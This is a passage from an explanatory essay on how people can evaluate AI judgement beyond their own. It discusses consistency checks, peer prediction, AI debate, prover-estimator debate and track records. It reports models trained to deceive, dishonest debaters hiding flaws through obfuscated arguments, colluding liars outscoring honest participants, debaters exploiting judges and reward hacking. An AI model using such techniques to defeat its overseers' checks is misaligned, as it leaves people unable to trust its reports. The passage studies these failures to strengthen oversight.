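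These results count against the idea that skill at checkable problems automatically produces good research judgement, at least for models of that generation. They also show that training can produce some of that judgement, apparently more than the experts had. The published pairs may be unusual, since researchers tend not to publish their failures, but the system also chose correctly 63.6 per cent of the time on unpublished ideas. However, all the ideas were ones that a numerical test could score. Predicting which idea will raise a score is only part of research judgement, and Kirgis's reviewers complained mostly about other parts, such as the choice of data and the conclusions the agents drew.

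### Philosophy with an answer key

In 2025 Carlsmith thought the best models were already decent at philosophy and better at it than most smart undergraduates. He has the expertise to judge this, but his view is one philosopher's impression. To measure how good models are at philosophy, researchers need philosophical questions with undisputed answers.

*A Dataset of Questions on Decision-Theoretic Reasoning in Newcomb-like Problems* (Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) collects questions from decision theory, the study of rational choice. In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor has put $1,000 in an open box and either $1 million or nothing in a closed one. You may take both boxes or only the closed one. The predictor put in the million only if it expected you to take the closed box alone.

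Causal decision theory evaluates a choice only by its effects. The money is already in place, so taking both boxes always gets you $1,000 more than taking only the closed one. Evidential decision theory also treats your choice as evidence of what the predictor did. If the predictor is right with probability r, the closed box alone is worth r × $1,000,000 on average, and both boxes are worth (1 − r) × $1,000,000 + $1,000. At r = 0.99 these come to $990,000 and $11,000, so the theory recommends taking only the closed box.

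Philosophers have argued for more than fifty years about which decision theory to follow, but they agree on what each theory recommends. For example, one can calculate that evidential decision theory recommends taking only the closed box whenever r is above 0.5005. The dataset's capability questions each have a single answer that experts would accept whichever theory they prefer. Its attitude questions, about what to do when the theories give different recommendations, have no answer key.

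Models that did better on the capability questions tended to favour evidential decision theory on the attitude questions. The models also differed in the text they learned from and in how their developers trained them, and either difference could explain the pattern, though someone who already accepts the theory might take it as a sign that better reasoners come to accept it. The capability questions test whether a model can work out what a philosophical theory implies, which is closer to mathematics than to deciding which theory is true.

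Researchers could create a problem with a known answer by planting a subtle mistake in a good argument. Carlsmith proposes this as a way to test methods of supervision. A model that found the mistake would show skill as a critic. It would be harder to tell whether the model had missed a mistake that nobody planted, as it is with scientific theories.

### Untrained, or a different ability?

This evidence may mean that models' judgement lags because developers have hardly trained or measured it. In the prediction experiment, a model that learned from a few thousand results overtook people who had spent years in the field, which supports this idea. It also helps explain why Claude Opus 4.8 did so well in Chen and colleagues' study and so badly in Kirgis and colleagues' study. Developers have trained models on enormous numbers of short, scored tasks but probably on very few unscored, week-long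 projects.

Money alone need not prevent such training. At $3,000 each, 10,000 projects like those of Kirgis and colleagues would cost $30 million, excluding experiments, and a large AI company could afford that. Marking the papers would be harder. If an expert who knew the question well spent two days on each paper, the reviews would take 20,000 days, or about 80 years of full-time work.

On the other reading, judgement is a different ability, and more of the current training will not produce it. Kirgis and colleagues told their agents to explore for longer, and had another model, Claude Fable 5, revise the control program after earlier failures. Neither change solved the problem. They also cite an experiment by Epoch AI in which leading models kept notes on a complex board game but were no better at it after 30 attempts. A system that can describe what went wrong and still not change course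 seems to lack something other than reasoning power. The research team disagreed about whether to call the missing ability creativity, judgement or the ability to let go of an early conclusion.

Lack of training seems a more plausible explanation for models' weakness at choosing between two ideas that somebody has already written down, because training has improved that skill. The explanation is less secure for their weakness at deciding to abandon a project. Better instructions and a second model made little difference there, though nobody in these experiments trained a model to make that decision. A more direct test would be to train a model to predict research results and then check whether it also became better at a different kind of judgement, such as knowing when to start again. If it did, a modest amount of training might improve judgement broadly; otherwise, developers would have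 to train each kind separately.

If each kind of problem needed its own training, learned systems would improve least at philosophy. The system that predicts research results learned from thousands of finished experiments, but nobody can assemble a comparable record of which moral arguments turned out to be sound.

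## How could people recognise judgement better than their own?

Without a record of which arguments turned out to be sound, people have to assess a system's arguments themselves. This works only while they are better judges than the system. In *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, David Manheim uses chess to show what happens when they no longer are.

In 1970 grandmasters could have graded the moves of Mac Hack VI, a program that won some tournaments but was much weaker than they were. Such grades would have ranked chess programs well for decades. By the late 1990s the grades would have become unreliable, because the moves grandmasters preferred were not always the ones that won, and ten years later they would have been useless. We know how strong modern programs are because they play one another. A grandmaster who only played against a program could not necessarily tell whether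 it was slightly stronger or far stronger.

Manheim argues that when competing judgements can't be tested in a direct contest, as with two pension reforms, people may mistake better judgement for error. Suppose 1,000 scans include 50 cancers that radiologists can see and 10 that they can't. If the radiologists' opinions are the answer key, a program that finds all 60 cancers appears to raise ten false alarms, while a program that finds only the visible 50 gets a perfect score. Researchers could find out which program was better by following the patients for a year. It is harder to show that an unusual treatment works, because if doctors reject it as a mistake, no patient receives it and there is no result to check.

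Researchers have developed several ways to test a system's answers without knowing the right ones. They can check whether the answers contradict each other, measure how well the answers predict other systems' answers, or have another system argue against them.

### Looking for contradictions

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, searched for sets of answers that could not all be right. Their rules have a common form. If some questions x₁, x₂, … are related in a way P, then the true answers must be related in a way Q, so the answers f(x₁), f(x₂), … from a model f should satisfy

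P(x₁, x₂, …) ⟹ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

For example, someone who gives Argentina a 50 per cent chance of winning the football World Cup must give it at least a 50 per cent chance of surviving the group stage. If he says 40 per cent, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, although the check can't show which.

The researchers first tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far better than any person. It rates each position from −1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win). The table shows how often it gave clearly different ratings to positions that should have had the same rating. A difference of 0.25 is an eighth of the scale.

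| Change that should not affect the rating | Positions tested | Ratings more than 0.25 apart |
|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns | 200,000 | 0.6% |
| Playing the program's own recommended move | 400,000 | 0.2% |
| Playing the only legal move | 400,000 | 0.05% |
| Swapping the two players' positions | 400,000 | 0.01% |

Such failures were rare, but a few were severe. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68 per cent chance of winning and recommended a move, then put Black's chance at zero once that move was played. When the researchers searched for bad cases instead of sampling at random, they found up to nine times as many. So a system can be much better than every person overall and still make mistakes that a beginner can recognise.

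They also tested forecasts by two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, against four rules. The probabilities that an event will and won't happen must add up to 1. Rewording a question should not change the answer. Forecasts of a sprint record can't get slower from one year to the next. Bayes' rule requires that P(A | B) × P(B) = P(B | A) × P(A). GPT-4 strongly violated the first rule in 10.9 per cent of tests, the second in 12.5 per cent, the third in 16.0 per cent and Bayes' rule in 58.8 per cent. The last figure looks worse than it is, because for Bayes' rule the researchers took the square root of the difference between the two sides. A difference of just over 0.04 therefore counted as a strong violation, whereas the probabilities in the first rule had to miss a total of 1 by more than 0.2.

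Telling GPT-4 to consider the opposite question alongside the original reduced the first kind of failure from 10.9 to 2.9 per cent. But failures on reworded questions rose from 12.5 to 17.3 per cent, so getting a system to pass one check may not make it more consistent in general.

In the bail experiment, GPT-3.5 Turbo read the records of 1,560 suspects, and versions of those records that the researchers had made better or worse. In 78 cases, or 5 per cent, it refused bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one. This test doesn't require knowing whether any suspect would have returned to court, so it avoids the problem of selective labels.

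These language models are old, and newer ones probably contradict themselves less. However, passing every check would not show that a system was right. A forecaster who answers 50 per cent to every yes/no question satisfies the rules on opposites, rewording and Bayes without knowing anything about the subject. Similarly, a judge who refuses bail to everyone passes the check that committing another crime should never improve a suspect's chance of bail.

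In ethics, people also have to agree on which cases are alike. Almost everyone accepts that an extra crime should not help a suspect get bail. But suppose a system rates switching off a dying patient's ventilator as acceptable and giving him a lethal injection as wrong. Some philosophers would call this a contradiction, and others would say that the two acts differ in an important way.

### Predicting other people's answers

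Peer prediction is a method from the branch of economics that designs rules to reward honesty. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) adapted it to language models. Presenting at ICLR 2026, a leading AI conference, Qiu and colleagues introduced the idea with a puzzle. A circle of radius 1 rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3. How many times does it turn?

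If a circle rolls once around the outside of another with three times its radius, it makes 4 turns. The obvious answer is 3, the ratio of the radii, but travelling around the larger circle adds a turn. Someone who knows no geometry could still find the better-informed people in a room by asking everyone for their own answer and for the answer they think a random person would give. This works because the better-informed can predict the mistakes of the less informed. A person who says 4 may well realise that most people will say 3, while a person who says 3 has no reason to expect a 4.

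In the version for language models, each participant only answers the question, and a separate model does the predicting. This predictor estimates how likely a second participant's answer is, first without seeing the first participant's answer and then after reading it. The first participant earns

log P(second answer | first answer) − log P(second answer)

If reading the first answer raises the predictor's probability from 0.2 to 0.5, the first participant earns ln(0.5/0.2) ≈ 0.92. If the answer is misleading and the probability falls to 0.1, the participant loses 0.69. Each participant's final score combines its results from all the pairings. The predictor can also earn a reward for accuracy, which gives it a reason to report its probabilities honestly.

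The guarantee assumes that the participants and predictors share the same initial beliefs about how everyone's answers are related. If they do, honest answers form an equilibrium, meaning no participant can expect to gain by lying while everyone else is honest. No other equilibrium gives participants a higher expected reward. Qiu and colleagues call the assumption of shared beliefs unrealistic, and prove that even without it, honesty is still approximately the best policy if the group is large and varied enough. Neither result covers participants who agree to lie together.

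To test the method, Qiu and colleagues trained a language model to deceive, then trained it again to favour answers with higher peer prediction scores. This second round recovered most of the lost accuracy without using any correct answers. The predictor was about a sixtieth of the model's size, but training on its scores worked better than having a model fifty times larger than the predictor grade the answers directly. Direct grading was worse than guessing when a deceptive model was 5 to 20 times the size of its grader, while peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than a hundredfold. They suggest that a weak predictor can't work out the answer alone, so it gains more from an honest answer and loses more from a misleading one.

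This is a promising result for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, but it was much weaker in subjects that depend on judgement. All the questions had answer keys, which the researchers used only afterwards to check the scores. Across mathematical topics, the correlation between the scores and accuracy was 0.80. In the humanities it was 0.02, so a high score there was almost no evidence that a model was right. The researchers suspect that the method works better in science because initial beliefs differ less in that field.

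The method can also reward a dishonest majority. In one experiment with four participants, the liars outscored the honest ones when they made up at least half the group, although the method held up better with a weaker predictor. And a participant gains nothing by reporting information that no other participant has, because it doesn't help predict the other answers. Yet an insight nobody else has is what people would most want to recognise in a superhuman adviser. The presentation proposes larger and more varied groups as a remedy for both problems, but describes this as more a rule of thumb than a robust solution.

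### Letting two systems argue

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) says the main hypothesis behind debate between AI systems is that, in many fields, it may be easier to find the flaws in a wrong answer than to verify a right one directly. The paper cites an earlier experiment in which people who read a model's criticisms of summaries found about 50 per cent more flaws than people working unaided.

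Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested debate on questions about science-fiction stories in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Two copies of a model read a story and had to defend different answers to a question about it. Each debater wrote up to 150 words in each of three rounds, after seeing the arguments from earlier rounds. They could quote the story, and software marked which quotations were genuine. A judge who had not read the story then chose between the two answers.

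For comparison, other judges questioned a single model that argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time. Researchers call this arrangement consultancy.

| Judges | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% correct | 78% | 88% |
| AI models | 48% correct | 54% | 76% |

When Khan and colleagues made the debaters more persuasive, AI judges became more accurate, but the judges became less accurate when the researchers did the same for a consultant who had no opponent to answer back.

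However, the debaters could win by quoting a text that the judge had not seen. No such text can settle a question of judgement, such as whether a company should merge with its rival. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) therefore tested AI judges on a wider range of questions, including mathematics, programming and logic. Debate beat consultancy on every task. But when the judges had the same information as the debaters, they did little or no better with debate than when answering alone.

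Kenton and colleagues also let the lone consultant choose which answer to defend. Judges then believed it as readily when it was wrong as when it was right. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one chatbot's answer is in the same position as these judges. A good chatbot is right far more often than the consultants in most of these experiments, but it has no opponent to alert users when it is wrong.

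The largest recent test with people, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), is less decisive than its title suggests. The researchers recruited 507 people to judge claims about little-known scientific and technical developments. One question was whether American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s had restricted an existing market or only supported exploratory research. About half the participants started with a false belief about the general topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent among people who read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent among those who questioned a single adviser.

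The rise after debate was statistically significant (p = 0.028), but the group had started well below 50 per cent, so guessing again at random would probably have improved its score too. The percentages are consistent with 38 correct answers from 92 people before the debate and 53 after it, and 92 tosses of a fair coin would produce at least 53 heads about 9 per cent of the time. Accuracy was higher when Carro and colleagues counted groups' answers as votes and gave more weight to confident judges, rising from 45.8 per cent before the debate to 65.3 per cent after it.

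Reading debates raised the accuracy of one AI judge, GPT-5.2, from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent. The accuracy of another, Claude Sonnet 4, fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, though that drop could have been due to chance.

Developers could also use debate during training, using the judge's decisions as rewards. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), one model proposes a solution, another criticises it, the first replies and a judge decides. Carro and colleagues describe this work as the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking compared with ordinary training on an AI's feedback. They also cite an experiment in which debaters trained on mathematics became more accurate but learned to exploit their judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four kinds of contest between an overseer and a stronger system. Debate was the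 most reliable of the four for a given gap in ability, but all four worked less well as the system grew stronger.

### When the flaw is too hard to find

A dishonest debater can hide a flaw by splitting an easy question into many difficult claims. Her opponent may know that one of these claims must be false but be unable to say which. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) addresses it by giving the debaters different jobs. The prover, Alice, splits her argument into claims. The estimator, Bob, gives each claim a probability of being true and doesn't have to find the false one. Alice then chooses a claim whose probability she says is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. Suppose she offers 100 independent claims and Bob gives each a 99 per cent chance of being true. He has found nothing wrong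 with any of them, but by his estimates the chance that all 100 are true is only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent.

The paper proves that an honest estimator can defeat any incorrect argument from a dishonest prover. The proof needs a further technical condition, called stability, to ensure that the method is also useful. The result is theoretical, and real questions of judgement don't always break down into claims that anyone can assign a probability to.

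Recchia and colleagues raise a different objection, which is that debate may select against a kind of judgement that might be superhuman. Some good judgements come from recognising patterns without being able to put them into words. An experienced nurse may sense that a patient is getting worse before any measurement shows it, while a colleague who thinks the patient is stable can point to normal readings. A debater rewarded for winning may learn to choose the answer that is easier to defend over the one that is more likely to be true.

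### Errors in work done by AI

Debate would help most where people can't find errors themselves. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to think that when AI systems do hard-to-supervise research, their errors may be harder to spot than those in human work, even if the systems aren't trying to deceive anyone.

Training rewards work that reviewers approve of, so the errors that remain will tend to be ones that reviewers miss. AI systems also make mistakes that a person wouldn't, so reviewers don't think to look for them. For example, an agent testing whether another model is secretly scheming might put "scheming" in the test file's name, which could reveal the test's purpose to the model. Some AI arguments may rely on concepts that people can't follow. Copies of a model share their training, so their mistakes are more likely to coincide than those of separate research groups. AI systems also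 produce so much work that reviewers may rush and not notice how one study depends on another.

These reasons are plausible, but nobody has measured how much harder AI errors are to find than comparable human ones. The reason about training has the most support, because of the earlier finding that human feedback made models more convincing without making them more accurate. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many errors in current AI work are relatively easy to catch. For instance, the human experts who reviewed the two AI-written papers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues easily found serious faults. The argument is mainly about systems whose work is good enough that the remaining errors are subtle.

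Even if every study is sound, people can draw the wrong conclusion when they combine them. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers by AI agents, each providing evidence that the next AI system is not scheming. Suppose a reviewer starts out thinking the system is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and each paper doubles the odds that it is safe. If the papers are independent, the odds of safety become 2¹⁰ = 1,024 to 1, so the chance of danger is about 0.1 per cent.

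Suppose that all ten papers rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave. The reviewer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the theory is false, in which case the papers would show nothing. The chance of danger is then 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 50 ≈ 10 per cent, which is a hundred times higher, although no paper contains a mistake. A government that asked ten copies of one model whether to go to war would have the same problem if it treated their answers as ten independent opinions.

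Engineers sometimes draw diagrams of which pieces of evidence depend on which. These could help with dependencies that people know about, but they can't reveal an assumption that nobody has noticed. Debate doesn't solve the problem either, because existing methods assume that judgements on separate points are straightforward to combine.

Using systems from different developers should make their errors less alike. Carro and colleagues gave AI judges either true or false beliefs about a topic, then had them discuss it in panels of seven. When all seven were copies of one model, judges in a correct minority gave up their answer 16.5 per cent of the time, while those in a mistaken minority adopted the right answer 8.6 per cent of the time. In panels of different models, judges in a correct minority gave up their answer less often (11.1 per cent), and those in a mistaken minority adopted the right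 answer more often (27.8 per cent).

### Does science correct such errors?

Scientists have often been wrong together, as they were about the aether, but physicists still developed relativity and quantum mechanics. Researchers build on a result, find that something doesn't work and trace the fault. On this view, nobody has to recognise superior judgement immediately. If an AI system proposes a surprising theory of superconductors, other people can try to make the materials it predicts, and their results will count for or against the theory regardless of what reviewers thought of it.

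This reply is strong wherever tests are easy to run and failures do little harm, and it applies to many practical decisions. For example, a retailer who doubts an AI system's pricing strategy can try it in twenty shops and compare them with twenty others.

Bowkis and colleagues accept that repeated testing has corrected many errors, but note that it works less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are hard to verify. They worry most about decisions that leave no chance to try again. If a company releases a dangerous AI system because a safety assessment wrongly found it safe, disaster could come before anyone finds the mistake. The same is true, to some extent, of a decision to start a war or redesign a country's constitution.

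Repeated testing can also be too slow to help the people affected. Physicists could wait decades for a better theory of light, but a patient choosing between two treatments can't wait for researchers to find out which is better. And repeated argument about ethics can change people's beliefs without any test of whether the new beliefs are better.

### Trust earned on other questions

People often take advice they can't check when it comes from someone who has been right before. They could treat an AI system the same way if they kept a suitable record of whether its past advice was right.

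A system's track record is most informative where the system disagreed with the best people. Suppose a system and a panel of experts answer 200 questions whose answers later become known, and they agree on 160. Those 160 can't show which is the better judge. If the system is right on 30 of the other 40, luck is a poor explanation, since a fair coin would do that well only about once in 900 attempts. It would then be reasonable to give the system's answer about a 75 per cent chance of being right in the next disagreement of the same kind, even if the experts find its reasoning strange.

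A system that does well on questions that resolve quickly may do worse on others, because quickly resolved questions tend to be short-term and clearly worded. In the experiments with the strategy game Freeciv, for example, models' forecasts went from slightly useful to slightly worse than useless as the forecast period lengthened.

When answers are expensive to check, people can avoid this bias by choosing at random which ones to investigate, after the system has given all of them. A hospital might order follow-up scans for 100 randomly chosen patients whom the system had declared healthy. The system could not answer differently for the cases that would be checked, and those cases would fairly represent the rest. Even 100 correct answers in a row would not prove that the system was nearly perfect, because a system that was wrong 3 per cent of the time would still have about a 5 per cent chance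 of getting them all right (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

Nobody can draw such a sample from questions that will never resolve. For those, the best available evidence is how well skills carry over between kinds of question that people can check, and that evidence is not very reassuring. Peer prediction scores tracked accuracy in mathematics but not in the humanities, and the model that excelled at research when it had a score to improve wrote two papers that deserved rejection. We may expect a person who is excellent at one demanding task to be sensible about related ones, but we have much less reason to expect this of AI systems.

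Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing methods of oversight on questions that specialists can answer and other people can't. Non-specialists would judge an AI system's work using a method such as debate, and researchers would check their judgements against the specialists' answers. If a method worked in many fields and across large differences in expertise, people would have some reason to trust it when the system surpassed the specialists too. They would still be assuming that errors beyond the specialists' understanding resemble the errors that specialists can find.

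If the question is whether to allow people to sell their kidneys, a system's good record of prediction could justify trusting its predictions about waiting lists and sellers' later health. The record could also show that the system reasons carefully and knows a great deal, both of which help in ethics. But it would not show that the system gives the right weight to a poor seller's freedom or to the pressure on him to sell, because a person can predict events very well and still care about the wrong things.

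The closest thing to a moral track record might be a list of cases in which people rejected a system's advice but later, after time away from the system and with better information, decided the advice was right. If the right answer is whatever we would accept after ideal reflection, a long list would be real evidence that the system was a good guide. A moral realist would still want to know why people's later judgements were closer to the truth than their first ones.
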